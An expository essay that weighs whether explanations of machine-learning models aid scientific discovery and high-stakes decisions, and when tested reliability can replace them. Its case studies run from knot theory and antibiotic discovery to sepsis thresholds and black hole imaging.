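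In his account, researchers assume that an unknown rule connects two sets of quantities, collect examples, and train a network to predict one set from the other. They study how the network behaves to form a hypothesis, which they refine over several rounds. High accuracy justifies looking further, even if it doesn't justify a conclusion.

Duede defends opaque models, but his argument also limits the case for explaining them. If scientists can make discoveries with a network that nobody understands, they don't need an explanation of it, and the value of an explanation depends on how much searching it saves them.

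### The signature of a knot

Duede's first example comes from Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, a collaboration between the company DeepMind and university mathematicians. A mathematical knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space. Mathematicians describe knots by *invariants*, quantities that stay the same however one bends the loop without cutting it. Some invariants come from geometry and others from algebra, and hardly any results connected the two. The project went roughly like this:

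1. The mathematicians chose about 12 geometric invariants and assembled a dataset of 2.7 million knots. For each knot, it listed these invariants and an algebraic one called the *signature*.
2. They trained a neural network to predict the signature from the geometric invariants. It was right 78% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing.
3. They measured how strongly the network's error reacted to each input, by averaging the size of the gradient over all the examples. Three inputs stood out. A second network that used only these three was about as accurate.
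4. The mathematicians combined the three numbers, here called a, b and λ, into a new quantity, the *natural slope*, which equals λa ÷ (a² + b²). The signature turned out to be roughly half the slope.
5. They conjectured that the difference between the slope and twice the signature is always less than a constant times the knot's volume, plus another constant. Several large datasets supported this, but the mathematicians then constructed knots that broke the rule.
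6. They added another geometric invariant, the *injectivity radius*, and proved the corrected version:

|2 × signature − slope| ≤ c × volume ÷ (injectivity radius)³

The proof does not depend on the network, so the attribution in step 3 contributed only to the search. It may have helped again in step 6, because the injectivity radius was one of the next most important inputs. Duede considers this help a computational convenience, since the team could have tried different combinations of inputs instead. There are 220 ways to choose three inputs out of 12. Davies and colleagues report that their models train within several hours on a machine with one graphics processor. At three hours each, one machine could have trained a model on every combination in about four weeks.

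Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, thinks that even the network was unnecessary. In *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* (2021), he divides the project into 11 steps and finds that machine learning played a part in only two. Neural networks work best with images or text, where thousands of inputs matter in complicated ways. This project had millions of examples but only 12 inputs, three of them relevant, so he expects that conventional statistics would have been enough. He also objects to the claim that the network guided the mathematicians' intuition. They used it to identify which quantities were worth studying, but reached an intuitive understanding of those quantities by themselves.

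Davis does not carry out the statistical analysis he has in mind, and a plain weighted sum of the inputs might have missed a relationship that involves dividing by a² + b². But standard methods exist for curved relationships, and his main point is convincing. The attribution shortened the list of candidates from 12 to three, which was a useful but small part of the work.

### Graphs too large to search

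The other result of Davies and colleagues is better evidence for the value of explanations. It concerns permutations, the different ways of ordering a list. A pair of permutations determines both a graph, here a set of points joined by arrows, and a short polynomial. According to a conjecture then 40 years old, one can calculate the polynomial from the graph alone. The graphs are hard to grasp intuitively. Some in the project had 362,880 points, according to Davis, while the polynomials had a degree of at most four.

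The researchers trained a network on 24,000 examples to predict the polynomial's coefficients from the graph. Its accuracy ranged from 63% to 98% depending on the coefficient, and rose to 95.6–99% when they gave it only a part of the graph suggested by earlier research. They used attribution to find the parts of each graph that mattered most to the network's predictions. Arrows representing a swap with the first or last item in the list appeared in these parts more often than expected. This pattern had not been obvious in advance, and the network was not given labels identifying the arrows. The pattern persisted when the team retrained the network ten times.

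By thinking about these arrows, the mathematicians found a way to split each graph into two simpler pieces. They proved that a certain split always yields the polynomial through a short formula, and conjectured that every split of this type does, which would settle the old conjecture. A computer confirmed the new conjecture for about three million graphs from shorter lists and more than 130,000 from longer ones, but in 2021 they had no proof.

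Davis accepts that his criticism of the knot result does not apply here, because there are so many inputs and their relationship to the answer is complex. He would still like to know how many ways of presenting the graph the team tried before finding one that helped. Duede's claim that attribution only saves computing time also looks weaker here. Unlike the 220 combinations of knot invariants, the combinations of arrows in a graph with hundreds of thousands of points are too many to test. The explanation gave the mathematicians a clue they would probably not have found by searching. It did not have to be reliable, because a bad clue would only have wasted some of their time and left them without a proof.

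### Aftershocks, with and without a network

Duede's second example involves no explanation of the network. In 2018, DeVries and colleagues divided the ground into small blocks and trained a network to predict which blocks would have an aftershock within a year of a large earthquake. They measured success by the *AUC*, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen block with an aftershock a higher score than a randomly chosen block without one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The best existing theory reached 0.583, and the network reached 0.85.

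The researchers then compared the network's predictions with maps of known physical quantities. Three quantities that geophysicists had not considered relevant, including the maximum change in shear stress, accounted for nearly all the variation in the predictions. Duede concludes that an opaque network gave scientists good reason to revise their theory, and that the revised theory can be supported by its own evidence.

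Mignan and Broccardo (2019) matched the network's performance with a much simpler model. Their logistic regression, described in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, reached an AUC of 0.85 using a measure of stress as its only input and two parameters, compared with the network's 13,451. A geophysicist could have read the importance of stress directly from this model, much as Rudin would recommend, though the model came after work on the network had drawn attention to the problem.

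When they then replaced stress with the distance from the earthquake and the average slip of the fault, the AUC rose to 0.86. Duede counts better predictions among the reasons to accept the revised theory, but a formula without stress predicts equally well. The theory therefore needs other support, such as its fit with established physics, which Duede also mentions. His distinction between discovery and justification still holds, but the example shows how easily a striking prediction used in discovery can come to be treated as justification.

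### From twelve million compounds to one in mice

Explanations are more prominent in a search for antibiotics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which Wong and Collins (2023) summarise in *‘Explainable’ AI identifies a new class of antibiotics*. The team used graph neural networks, which treat a molecule as atoms joined by bonds. Some networks predicted whether a compound would stop the growth of *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of infections, and others predicted whether it would kill human cells.

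| Step | Compounds | Does it use explanations? |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory tests that supplied the training data | 39,312 | No |
| Predictions of activity and toxicity | 12,076,365 | No |
| Left after filters for activity, low toxicity, novelty and suitability as a drug | 3,646 | No |
| Searched for a rationale | 380 | Yes |
| Studied in detail because they shared a promising rationale | 2 | Yes |
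| Effective in two mouse models of infection | 1 | No |

A *rationale* is a part of the molecule that accounts for much of its predicted activity. To find one, a program repeatedly removes atoms and bonds and runs the network on what is left, looking for a part that is sufficient in the sense used earlier for measures of faithfulness. The two compounds that shared the chosen rationale worked against MRSA, a form of the bacterium that resists many antibiotics.

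The predictions and filters had eliminated all but three in every 10,000 compounds before anyone looked for a rationale. The rationales then made it possible to see that different compounds belonged in the same group. This helps chemists, who can try to improve a drug by keeping the part of the molecule that seems to make it effective and changing the rest.

It is harder to say how much the explanations helped, because a chemist could also have grouped the 3,646 compounds by shared structure without the network. To measure the benefit, researchers would have to test equal numbers of compounds chosen by rationale, by ordinary structural similarity and by highest score. Wong and Collins report that their approach substantially increased the rate of true discoveries. Lynn Silver, an outside expert quoted in the same article, writes that the system "may well improve the odds" compared with random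 screening. But a comparison with random screening can't separate the benefit of the explanations from that of the predictions.

The same laboratory had already found an antibiotic without explanations, needing only a model's predictions and laboratory tests. *A Computational Workflow Integrating Explainable AI and Database Mining* describes how Stokes and colleagues trained a network on 2,335 compounds and used it to identify halicin, which acts against a broad range of bacteria through a new mechanism.

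The rationales also did not show how the new compounds kill bacteria. Wong and Collins call their models "mechanism agnostic", and they needed experiments to establish that the compounds disrupt the difference in acidity across the bacterial membrane. A later review, *Advances in deep learning for antimicrobial research*, nevertheless credits the study with proving that machine learning models for drug discovery can be interpretable. The experiments proved that the compounds work, but the compounds would work even if the rationales misdescribed the network.

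### Grandmasters and judges

If a model is better than any human at a task, explaining it might teach experts something no human knows. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut and colleagues, 2023) tested this with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. The researchers looked for concepts inside its network and used chess puzzles to teach grandmasters the ones they found.

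One concept combined improving one's own pieces with restricting the opponent's. In one puzzle, AlphaZero's plan was to use a bishop to provoke a pawn push that left the opponent with a lasting weakness, then retreat the bishop to a better square. The grandmaster made the natural move, sending the bishop to the better square at once, but acknowledged the strength of the provocation after seeing AlphaZero's calculations. For this concept, the grandmaster found AlphaZero's plan in none of four puzzles before the training and in two of four afterwards.

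This result is encouraging, but it rests on very little data. If the eight puzzles were equally hard and the training had no effect, both successes would still fall in the second set about 21% of the time (6 in 28). Schut and colleagues only "speculate" that people can learn the concept, and they note that human players already use such provocative bishop moves. It is also unclear what the analysis of the network contributed, because the grandmaster studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations, while the analysis was used to choose the positions. A fair test would give other grandmasters the same number of AlphaZero's games, chosen without the analysis, and compare their progress.

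In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (2024), the economists Ludwig and Mullainathan used a model to generate hypotheses about human behaviour. The model used defendants' mugshots to predict whom judges would jail, and people then tried to name the differences between faces with high and low predicted chances of jail. One resulting hypothesis was that judges are more lenient with defendants who look well groomed.

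This case depends on explanation more than the others do, because researchers cannot form a hypothesis from photograph scores until someone can describe how high-scoring photographs differ from low-scoring ones. Researchers still need to test the hypothesis on judges, because a well-groomed appearance may go together with something else that judges notice, such as sobriety or steady employment. They could show judges the same case file with different photographs of the same person and see whether the decisions change.

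### The optimistic case

In *Explainable AI*, Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026) expect much more from explanations than these cases have delivered. They argue that networks that outperform people at scientific tasks contain rich representations of physical phenomena, and that explanation methods combined with causal analysis could extract this knowledge so that people "learn from the learners". They also expect explanations to help engineers design better machines and auditors certify them.

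Much of their evidence for discovery comes from methods that search for short equations. One of these, SINDy, starts with a library of candidate terms and describes how a system changes as

rate of change = ξ₁ × term 1 + ξ₂ × term 2 + …

SINDy builds an equation from a library of candidate terms. It looks for coefficients ξ that fit the data while setting as many of them as possible to zero. For a swinging pendulum, the library might include the angle, its square and its sine. With good data, only the sine should remain in the equation for the pendulum's acceleration, as in the textbook law. If researchers have only a video of the pendulum, an autoencoder can compress each frame into two numbers that stand in for angle and speed, and SINDy can then search for an equation that connects them. According to Vinuesa and colleagues, such methods have produced entirely new models of turbulence,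 plasmas and geophysical flows.

These impressive results support readable models more than they support explanations of black boxes. A physicist can test a short equation without knowing anything about the program that found it. The same is true of an older success that Allen and colleagues describe. In 2000, researchers clustered breast tumours by gene activity and found subtypes that led to new ways of diagnosing and treating the disease. The subtypes were themselves the discovery, so nobody had to explain a separate model.

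Vinuesa and colleagues also describe a post-hoc explanation that proved useful in practice. Engineers used SHAP to identify the most important structures in a turbulent flow, then trained a control program with a reward based on those structures. The program controlled the flow very effectively. Engineers can measure drag, so they can test whether acting on the explanation helps. In this respect the example is stronger than a saliency map that merely looks sensible to an expert.

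They concede that explanations can be illusory and ask researchers to check each one for faithfulness and stability. Those checks test only the model, so the larger hope of finding causes also depends on intervening in the flow itself or knowing the physics.

### When the model writes the argument

By 2026, models were contributing to mathematics without anyone having to explain them. *The Industrialization of Research* (Jeannot, 2026) gives two examples. In February, the computer scientist Donald Knuth described how Claude Opus 4.6 had solved a combinatorics problem he had spent several weeks on. The model took a few hours and about thirty rounds of exploration. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. It constructed a family of counterexamples using tools from algebraic number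 theory that nobody had thought to apply to the problem.

The network in the knot project could only predict signatures, and the mathematicians had to work out why its predictions succeeded. The OpenAI model produced the mathematics itself, so other mathematicians can follow the argument, check it (increasingly with software that verifies proofs) and apply its techniques to other problems. How the model arrived at the idea is interesting but does not affect whether the conjecture is false, as one would expect from Duede's distinction.

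Mathematics is unusually favourable to this approach, because a correct proof is a complete justification. When a model writes a persuasive argument for a new drug, the laboratory work still has to be done. Jeannot also fears that AI will produce scientific theories that no human can understand, and that people will accept them because they predict well, as they accept a chess engine's moves because it wins. The Erdős result does not support that fear, since mathematicians value it partly for a connection they can now understand. The fear remains a serious concern for theories supported mainly by their predictive success.

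### Illusions of understanding

Duede's distinction holds for individual findings, because where an idea came from doesn't affect whether a proof is valid or an antibiotic works. But it doesn't ensure that scientists investigate a good range of ideas. If thousands of laboratories use similar models to choose their hypotheses, every published result could be sound while whole areas of science are neglected.

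Messeri and Crockett (2024) describe this danger, among others, in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*. They reviewed scientists' proposals for AI and found four roles: an "Oracle" that digests the literature and suggests hypotheses, a "Surrogate" that replaces human participants or other sources of data, a "Quant" that analyses data too large or complex for people, and an "Arbiter" that judges papers and grant proposals. In each role, scientists hope that AI will make research faster and more objective. Messeri and Crockett warn that it could instead lead scientists to "produce more but understand less". They name three illusions, each of which implies something researchers could look for.

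| Illusion | The mistaken belief | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|---|
| Explanatory depth | "We understand this phenomenon, because our model predicts it" | Scientists with accurate models rate their understanding higher than they can demonstrate |
| Exploratory breadth | "We are testing all the hypotheses", when they test those that suit AI | Topics and methods narrow as AI use grows, and scientists do not notice |
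| Objectivity | "The AI has no standpoint", or "it represents everyone's" | Scientists look for bias in AI output less than in a colleague's work |

The illusion of explanatory depth has the best experimental support, though mainly from studies of people outside science. Messeri and Crockett cite two such studies. In one, online participants reported understanding a phenomenon better after learning that scientists understood it. In the other, students who answered test questions with AI assistance overestimated their own knowledge. A physicist who has worked with a model for years may judge her own understanding more accurately than these participants and students did. But scientists often use AI outside their specialty, where they are less likely to notice that a result is too good to be true.

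Messeri and Crockett note that when online studies became popular in social science, questionnaires became more common than measurements of behaviour because they are easier to put on a website, although nobody had decided that behaviour mattered less. AI could similarly narrow the range of questions scientists explore, with less work on those that are hard to express in numbers or for which little data exists.

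Even some critics of AI believe it is objective. Jeannot's essay, which is mostly a warning, lists "No confirmation bias, no disciplinary blind spots" among the advantages of AI-driven research. Messeri and Crockett would reply that a model reflects the standpoints of its developers and of the people who produced its training data. Replacing human participants with a language model carries the same risk. Scientific American's *Too Much Trust in AI Poses Unexpected Threats to the Scientific Process*, an interview with both researchers, mentions an experiment that repeated Milgram's obedience study with participants simulated by ChatGPT. As in the original, most of the participants gave the supposed electric shocks, with 75% going to 300 volts or more. But the model was very probably trained on texts that describe Milgram's results, so the match may reveal little about how real people would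 behave in a new situation.

One can object that this argument is largely conceptual. Messeri and Crockett combined scientists' hopes for AI with findings from psychology and the study of science, but they did not measure whether scientists who use AI have these illusions. They also acknowledge that any new tool can create a *monoculture*, their term for a field in which one approach crowds out the others. The microscope presumably drew biologists towards things they could see through it, and few people regret that. Crockett also told Scientific American that advances in AI let scientists ask questions they could not ask before. Settling whether AI makes science broader or narrower overall therefore requires data.

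### Narrower topics and leaked answers

In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed a large part of the scientific literature and found that scientists who use AI publish more papers and receive more citations, while the range of topics studied shrinks.

A small invented example shows how these findings are compatible. Suppose 100 teams each publish one paper a year, spread evenly over 50 topics. Ten of the topics have plenty of data, and these account for 20 of the papers. Now 40 teams adopt AI, move to those ten topics and publish three papers each, while the other 60 stay evenly spread over all 50 topics and still publish one each. The total rises from 100 papers to 180, and the number on those ten topics rises from 20 to 132. Every team that adopted AI publishes more, but the other 40 topics fall from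 80 papers to 48.

Productive and well-funded scientists may adopt new tools earlier, so the difference in output between AI users and non-users does not measure AI's effect on output. A narrower range of topics is also not always a loss, since a field may be concentrating on its most promising problems. The illusion of exploratory breadth is a claim about what scientists believe, so to test it, researchers would have to ask scientists how much of their field's range they think current work covers and compare the answers with the measured range. Without such a survey, the literature data support the idea of a monoculture but do not show whether scientists overestimate the breadth of current work.

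There is better evidence that scientists make a related mistake, which is trusting a model's measured accuracy too much. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) documented *data leakage*, a common error, across many fields. Leakage occurs when information that would not be available in real use reaches the model during training or testing, so that the test exaggerates how well the model predicts. For example, one scan of a patient may be in the training data and another in the test data. In research on predicting civil wars, complex models had seemed far better than logistic regression, but the advantage largely disappeared once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected such errors. Messeri and Crockett think this kind of overoptimism is likely when scientists use methods whose limits they do not know well.

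Automation could make these errors harder to catch. Jeannot warns that when AI systems propose hypotheses, run experiments and interpret the results in a closed loop, a mistake in one step becomes the input of the next. If each of ten steps is independently right 95% of the time and nothing catches the mistakes, the whole chain is right only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). Jeannot adds that if a machine can do a doctoral student's work in hours, laboratories may train fewer young scientists, leaving fewer people able to correct the machine.

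Explanations can help detect some kinds of leakage. Suppose a model predicts high blood pressure from medical records that include prescriptions. A feature attribution would probably rank blood pressure drugs highest, and a doctor would see that the prescriptions revealed the diagnosis. But if the same patients appear in the training and test data, the attribution may list sensible features, such as age and weight, and the inflated accuracy will make the list look better supported than it is. To find that error, someone has to check how the researchers divided the data.

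## Whether tested reliability can replace explanation

Checking how researchers divided their data is part of testing a model and does not require explaining the model. Some doctors and philosophers would extend this reliance on testing to high-stakes decisions in general. They consider good evidence that a model performs well more important than knowing how it works.

### Medicines that nobody understood

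Medicine provides the main precedent. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and researchers are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. Meanwhile, treatments based on plausible theories have harmed patients. Surgeons removed as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer, believing this made a recurrence less likely, until clinical trials proved them wrong. In another trial, researchers gave large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, hoping to protect them. The researchers stopped the trial early because the people taking the supplements developed more cancer and died at a higher rate than the control group.

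A hospital that rejects an accurate black-box model because nobody can explain it might be making a mistake. If the model finds more tumours than an interpretable one, some patients will be diagnosed late because of the hospital's choice. The doctors who would use the model cannot fully explain their own judgements either.

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that medicine requires more understanding of some tools than of others. For example, only specialists may operate X-ray machines, because the machines can fail in ways that the user has to control. This is fair, but a radiographer mainly needs to know when the machine fails, which testing can also reveal.

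Both sides also point out that about nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved. Defenders of testing conclude that theories are a poor guide to what works. Cinà and colleagues conclude that developers should first use explanations to discard clinically implausible models, because trials are too slow and expensive to run on models whose workings nobody has examined. Even a crude filter could save money. But most of the failed drugs also had a plausible theory behind them, so a model that passes the filter still needs a trial.

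### Trusting a process

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend opaque medical models with a theory of knowledge called *reliabilism*. It holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Suppose a black box calculates doses of chemotherapy. Staff are justified in believing that a dose is right if the system usually gets doses right. Durán and Jongsma list four kinds of evidence for this:

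- comparisons of the system's results with known solutions and experimental data;
- checks on whether the results survive changes to the model's assumptions;
- a history of successful and unsuccessful use;
- the judgement of experts.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that explaining a black box with a second algorithm only moves the problem, because someone then needs a reason to trust the second algorithm. This is a good argument against accepting a heatmap without checking it, but a weaker one against explanations that people can test by changing the input and rerunning the model. It does not apply to models that people can read directly. Durán and Jongsma also suggest transparency as a further sign of reliability, and at one point call it necessary, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that reliabilism does not require it.

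A more serious difficulty, which philosophers call the *generality problem*, is deciding which process's reliability to measure. Durán and Jongsma note that Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments, was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen. A prediction about an 80-year-old woman in Copenhagen can be counted as a use of the model on everyone, in Copenhagen, or on women of 80, and the error rate may differ for each. A narrower description fits her better but leaves fewer test cases to estimate the error rate from.

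### No failures in 1,000 cases

Suppose a model makes no serious errors in a test on n patients. If its true error rate were p, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

| Patients tested without a serious error | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
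| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A model that makes no serious errors on 1,000 test patients could still make about 300 among the next 100,000. If only 50 of the 1,000 have a certain blood disorder, the error rate for people with that disorder could be nearly 6%. A model that fails one in twenty of them would still make no errors in a test on 50 about 8% of the time, since 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08. If it failed one in twenty people in each of ten groups of that size, there would be a 55% chance that the test showed no errors in at least one group.

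The calculation also assumes that the test cases are independent and that future patients come from the same population as the tested ones. A thousand scans from one machine may provide much less information than a thousand scans from many machines.

Reading a model can settle some questions that sampling cannot. Anyone who reads a list of three rules can see that it never uses the blood disorder for any patient. But the rules may still be wrong more often for people with the disorder, and finding that out requires data about those people.

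### What a drug trial measures

A drug trial randomly assigns patients to the drug or a control treatment and compares their health afterwards, so it measures the effect of giving the drug. Most tests of models instead compare predictions with outcomes already in the records. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, warn that high accuracy on past data does not establish that a model is useful for diagnosis. The pneumonia model would have passed a test on past records, although acting on its predictions could have killed asthmatic patients.

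Defenders of testing reasonably reply that the model correctly predicted how patients fare under the usual care, and that the mistake would have been to use it to decide how much care to give. They would allow a model only for the task it was tested on, much as regulators approve a drug for particular illnesses. They would also run trials comparing patients treated with and without the model.

Even a trial can miss harm to a minority of patients. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 patients receive care with a model and 10,000 without. Among the 9,000 patients in each group who don't have a certain condition, the model reduces deaths from 900 to 810. Among the 1,000 who have it, the model increases deaths from 50 to 100. Total deaths fall from 950 to 910, so the model appears beneficial overall. Researchers would discover the harm if they analysed those 1,000 patients separately,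 but they might have no reason to do so unless someone had inspected the model and noticed how it handles the condition.

Test results for drugs also transfer to new settings better than test results for models. An aspirin tablet has the same composition in every hospital, while a model's inputs depend on local scanners and record-keeping. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) describes an extreme case from cosmology. A network could estimate the density of matter in a simulated universe to within about 10% from a single galaxy, but it failed on galaxies from a different simulation program. Testing it on held-out galaxies from the original program would not have revealed this problem. For the same reason, a hospital that buys a new scanner has to test its model again.

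### Errors that leave no trace

Some decisions make it impossible to observe whether the alternative would have been better. Suppose a bank lends to 700 of 1,000 applicants and 35 of the borrowers default. The bank knows that these 35 approvals were wrong, but it never learns how many of the 300 refused applicants would have repaid, so its error rate could be anything from 3.5% to 33.5%. It could estimate the rate by lending to a random sample of the people it would normally refuse, at some cost. A court can hardly test its decisions by releasing a random sample of defendants it considers dangerous.

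Medical predictions can also change the outcomes that researchers use to test them. If a model warns of an infection and a doctor prevents it with antibiotics, the warning will look like a false alarm in the records. Explanations cannot show what would have happened without treatment either, though they may show that a decision depended on a fact someone can check.

### Two ways to play safe

People can know a model's error rate exactly and still disagree about how to act on its predictions. Durán and Jongsma discuss a model that predicts whether a premature baby will develop sepsis, a life-threatening infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics as soon as the model predicts a raised risk. Others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects, and both groups believe they are putting safety first.

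In a hypothetical group of 1,000 babies, doctors could use either of two thresholds for treatment. With the low threshold, they would miss 5 infections and treat 200 healthy babies. With the high one, they would miss 20 infections and treat 50 healthy babies. The high threshold gives the right decision for 93% of the babies and the low one for only 79.5%. But the low threshold is better if a missed infection is more than ten times as bad as an unnecessary course of antibiotics, because it prevents 15 missed infections while adding 150 unnecessary courses. Neither accuracy figures nor an explanation of the model can show how much worse a missed infection is than an unnecessary course. Durán and Jongsma conclude that reliability justifies believing a result but does not yet justify acting on it, and that doctors and patients have to deliberate about what to do.

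### False hope and confused aims

Testing may still be better if explanations have worse faults. Ghassemi and colleagues argued in 2021 that current explanation methods offer false hope when applied to individual patients. As Cinà and colleagues summarise the argument, explanations can help people study a model's general behaviour, but users often cannot tell whether the explanation of a single prediction is sensible, so they fall back on intuition.

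Cinà and colleagues think this applies mainly to images, where a highlighted kidney does not show what the model responded to. In health records, a feature such as blood glucose has a clear meaning, and a doctor may notice that the model treats a worrying test result as harmless. That gives her something to investigate, but she still cannot tell whether the explanation is faithful, and feature attributions for tabular data can also be badly misleading.

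Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, agree that post-hoc explanations are no "silver bullet" but consider them useful. They claim that even approximate explanations can improve users' working knowledge of a model, make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate, and help clinicians justify their decisions. Experiments can test the accuracy claim directly, and so far they have found small and uncertain gains. But even if Ghassemi and colleagues are entirely right about the weakness of explanations, that would not make a small or outdated test more reliable.

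Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, argues, like Lipton, that the word "interpretability" has no precise meaning, and that people usually want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as justification or non-discrimination. If so, they should pursue that aim directly. For example, a bank that worries about discrimination can compare its model's error rates for men and women without interpreting the model. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, similarly treats opacity as a problem only if it interferes with making sure that models work in new settings or with improving the decisions clinicians make with them.

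The legal scholars Babic and Cohen (2024) apply a similar test to the law. They argue that current explainability methods often fail to guide people's actions, reveal the actual reasons for a decision, or support judgements such as blame. They doubt that the law should require explainability while these methods fall short.

Krishnan's argument is convincing for aims that someone can name and measure. It does not cover the incompleteness that Doshi-Velez and Kim described. A bank can't measure a form of unfairness that nobody has thought of, but someone reading the model might notice it. This supports readable models more than post-hoc explanations, which did not help participants in the dog-breed experiment find an unexpected cue.

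### Cross-checking a black hole

Astronomers rely on methods they cannot fully follow, and comparing the results of several methods can take the place of an explanation. The Event Horizon Telescope combines data from radio telescopes around the world. The data have large gaps, so many different images would fit them, and algorithms have to fill the gaps using assumptions. The collaboration therefore makes images with several methods and compares them. It trusts the ring around the black hole, which the methods largely agree on, but not the bright spots on the ring, whose positions depend on the method.

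The collaboration's official images use no machine learning, but data are arriving faster than it can analyse them. Doboszewski and Elder propose conditions for trusting opaque methods, including neural networks:

1. The training data cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities.
2. Researchers keep track of biases that their choices may introduce.
3. They first test the method where other methods have already produced trusted results.
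4. If they use it beyond that territory, its results have to agree with those of independent methods.

A search for asteroids in Hubble Space Telescope images shows how the first three can work. Volunteers found 1,488 asteroid trails, and a network trained on their classifications found 2,487 more. Astronomers examined these and confirmed 1,701. They did not need to know how the network recognised a trail, because they could check the images themselves.

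The fourth condition is harder to meet. PRIMO, a machine learning method, produced a sharper image of the black hole in the galaxy M87 by learning from 30,720 simulated images. The image's finest details are too small for the telescopes to resolve, so there is nothing to check them against. PRIMO also builds on earlier results from the same data, so agreement with those results is weaker evidence that the image is accurate.

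Cross-checks have another limit, which appeared when the collaboration simulated the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. No simulation satisfied all eleven constraints from observations. Six seemed to at first, but each failed at least one when the researchers ran it for longer. The researchers cannot tell whether the physics is incomplete, a measurement is wrong, or the computation is at fault. Doboszewski and Elder consider this the most troubling opacity in the field, although it involves no machine learning. The tests show that something is wrong, but the researchers cannot fix it without knowing which assumption is responsible.

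The stakes in astronomy are also low. As Doboszewski and Elder note, a biased conclusion about a black hole is unlikely to seriously harm anyone.

### A proof certified by a machine

Mathematics has a stronger check than agreement between methods. The Quantum Insider reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) that an AI research system run by the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about quantum computers, in early November 2026. The theorem means that, for most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot answer a yes-or-no question about a body of data with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs.

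In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that the proof of the conjecture has a certificate from Lean. Lean is a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic and the accepted axioms. Its certificate is valid whether or not anyone understands the proof or the model that found it. People only need to confirm that the formal statement Lean checked is the conjecture. Human experts have since studied and understood the proof, which may help them prove other theorems, but the certificate had already given them excellent reason to believe this one.

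A loan decision cannot have such a certificate, because whether an applicant will repay does not follow logically from her file. Two people with identical files can behave differently. A program could prove that the bank's software calculates its formula correctly, or that changing only the applicant's age never changes the result, but neither proof would show that the formula predicts repayment correctly. A diagnosis does not follow logically from a scan either, though a doctor can sometimes order a biopsy. Like the astronomers' look at each asteroid trail, a biopsy checks the individual case by an independent method, whereas a model's average accuracy only describes how it performs over many cases.

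### What regulators ask for

American regulators mostly ask for evidence of performance. In 2018, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised a system that detects diabetic eye disease without a specialist reading the images, after a trial in primary care clinics. But the FDA clears most AI devices as substantially equivalent to an existing device, which usually doesn't require a new clinical trial. A model can also change after approval, unlike a drug's formula, so the FDA's final guidance from December 2024 describes how a company can get advance approval for planned changes by specifying the changes and how it will test them.

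American law also lets explanation replace some of this scrutiny. Since 2016, it has exempted certain software that advises doctors from regulation as a medical device, provided the doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify. The exemption assumes that doctors will review the basis and catch the errors, but experiments on explanations give little reason to expect this.

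The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be both suitably accurate and transparent enough for users to interpret their output, though the rules for such systems do not apply yet. Baydili and colleagues go further on evidence, calling for tests at independent institutions and on new patients, separate analysis of subgroups, studies of the effect on care, and monitoring after release.

Clinicians depend heavily on these institutions. Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians cared less about technical transparency than about how to act on a model's output, and largely left questions of trust and accountability to institutions. Yet they reported limited support for handling uncertain or wrong outputs. The sample is small, but the interviews suggest that few clinicians could make up for weak testing requirements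 themselves.

### When testing is enough

Validation can be enough without an explanation if several conditions all hold. The true outcome must become known, including for people the model rejects or declares healthy. The test needs enough cases from every group that matters, and those cases must resemble future ones. It should measure what happens when people use the model, unless it is already well established that correct predictions lead to better decisions. Someone must also have chosen the error threshold openly and must keep monitoring the model after release.

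Tested reliability can come close to replacing explanation in screening for diabetic eye disease, because specialists can grade the images of patients whom the model has cleared, and doctors already know how to treat the disease. Bail decisions cannot be checked in the same way, because nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done. Even when a model is well tested, people who want to contest a decision still need to be given reasons.

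An explanation is most useful for problems that a test score cannot locate. When a model fails, engineers need to know what to repair. A doctor using a model, or a judge using COMPAS, may need to know whether it already uses an important fact, and a list of its inputs may be enough to answer that.

Explanations can also help researchers decide what to test. Twenty yes-or-no characteristics define more than a million possible groups of patients, so nobody can test them all. If an explanation suggests that a model relies on the type of scanner, the hospital can compare the model's accuracy across scanners. If the model remains accurate on all of them, including for the patients usually scanned on each one, the hospital has good reason to keep it, even if the explanation looked odd.
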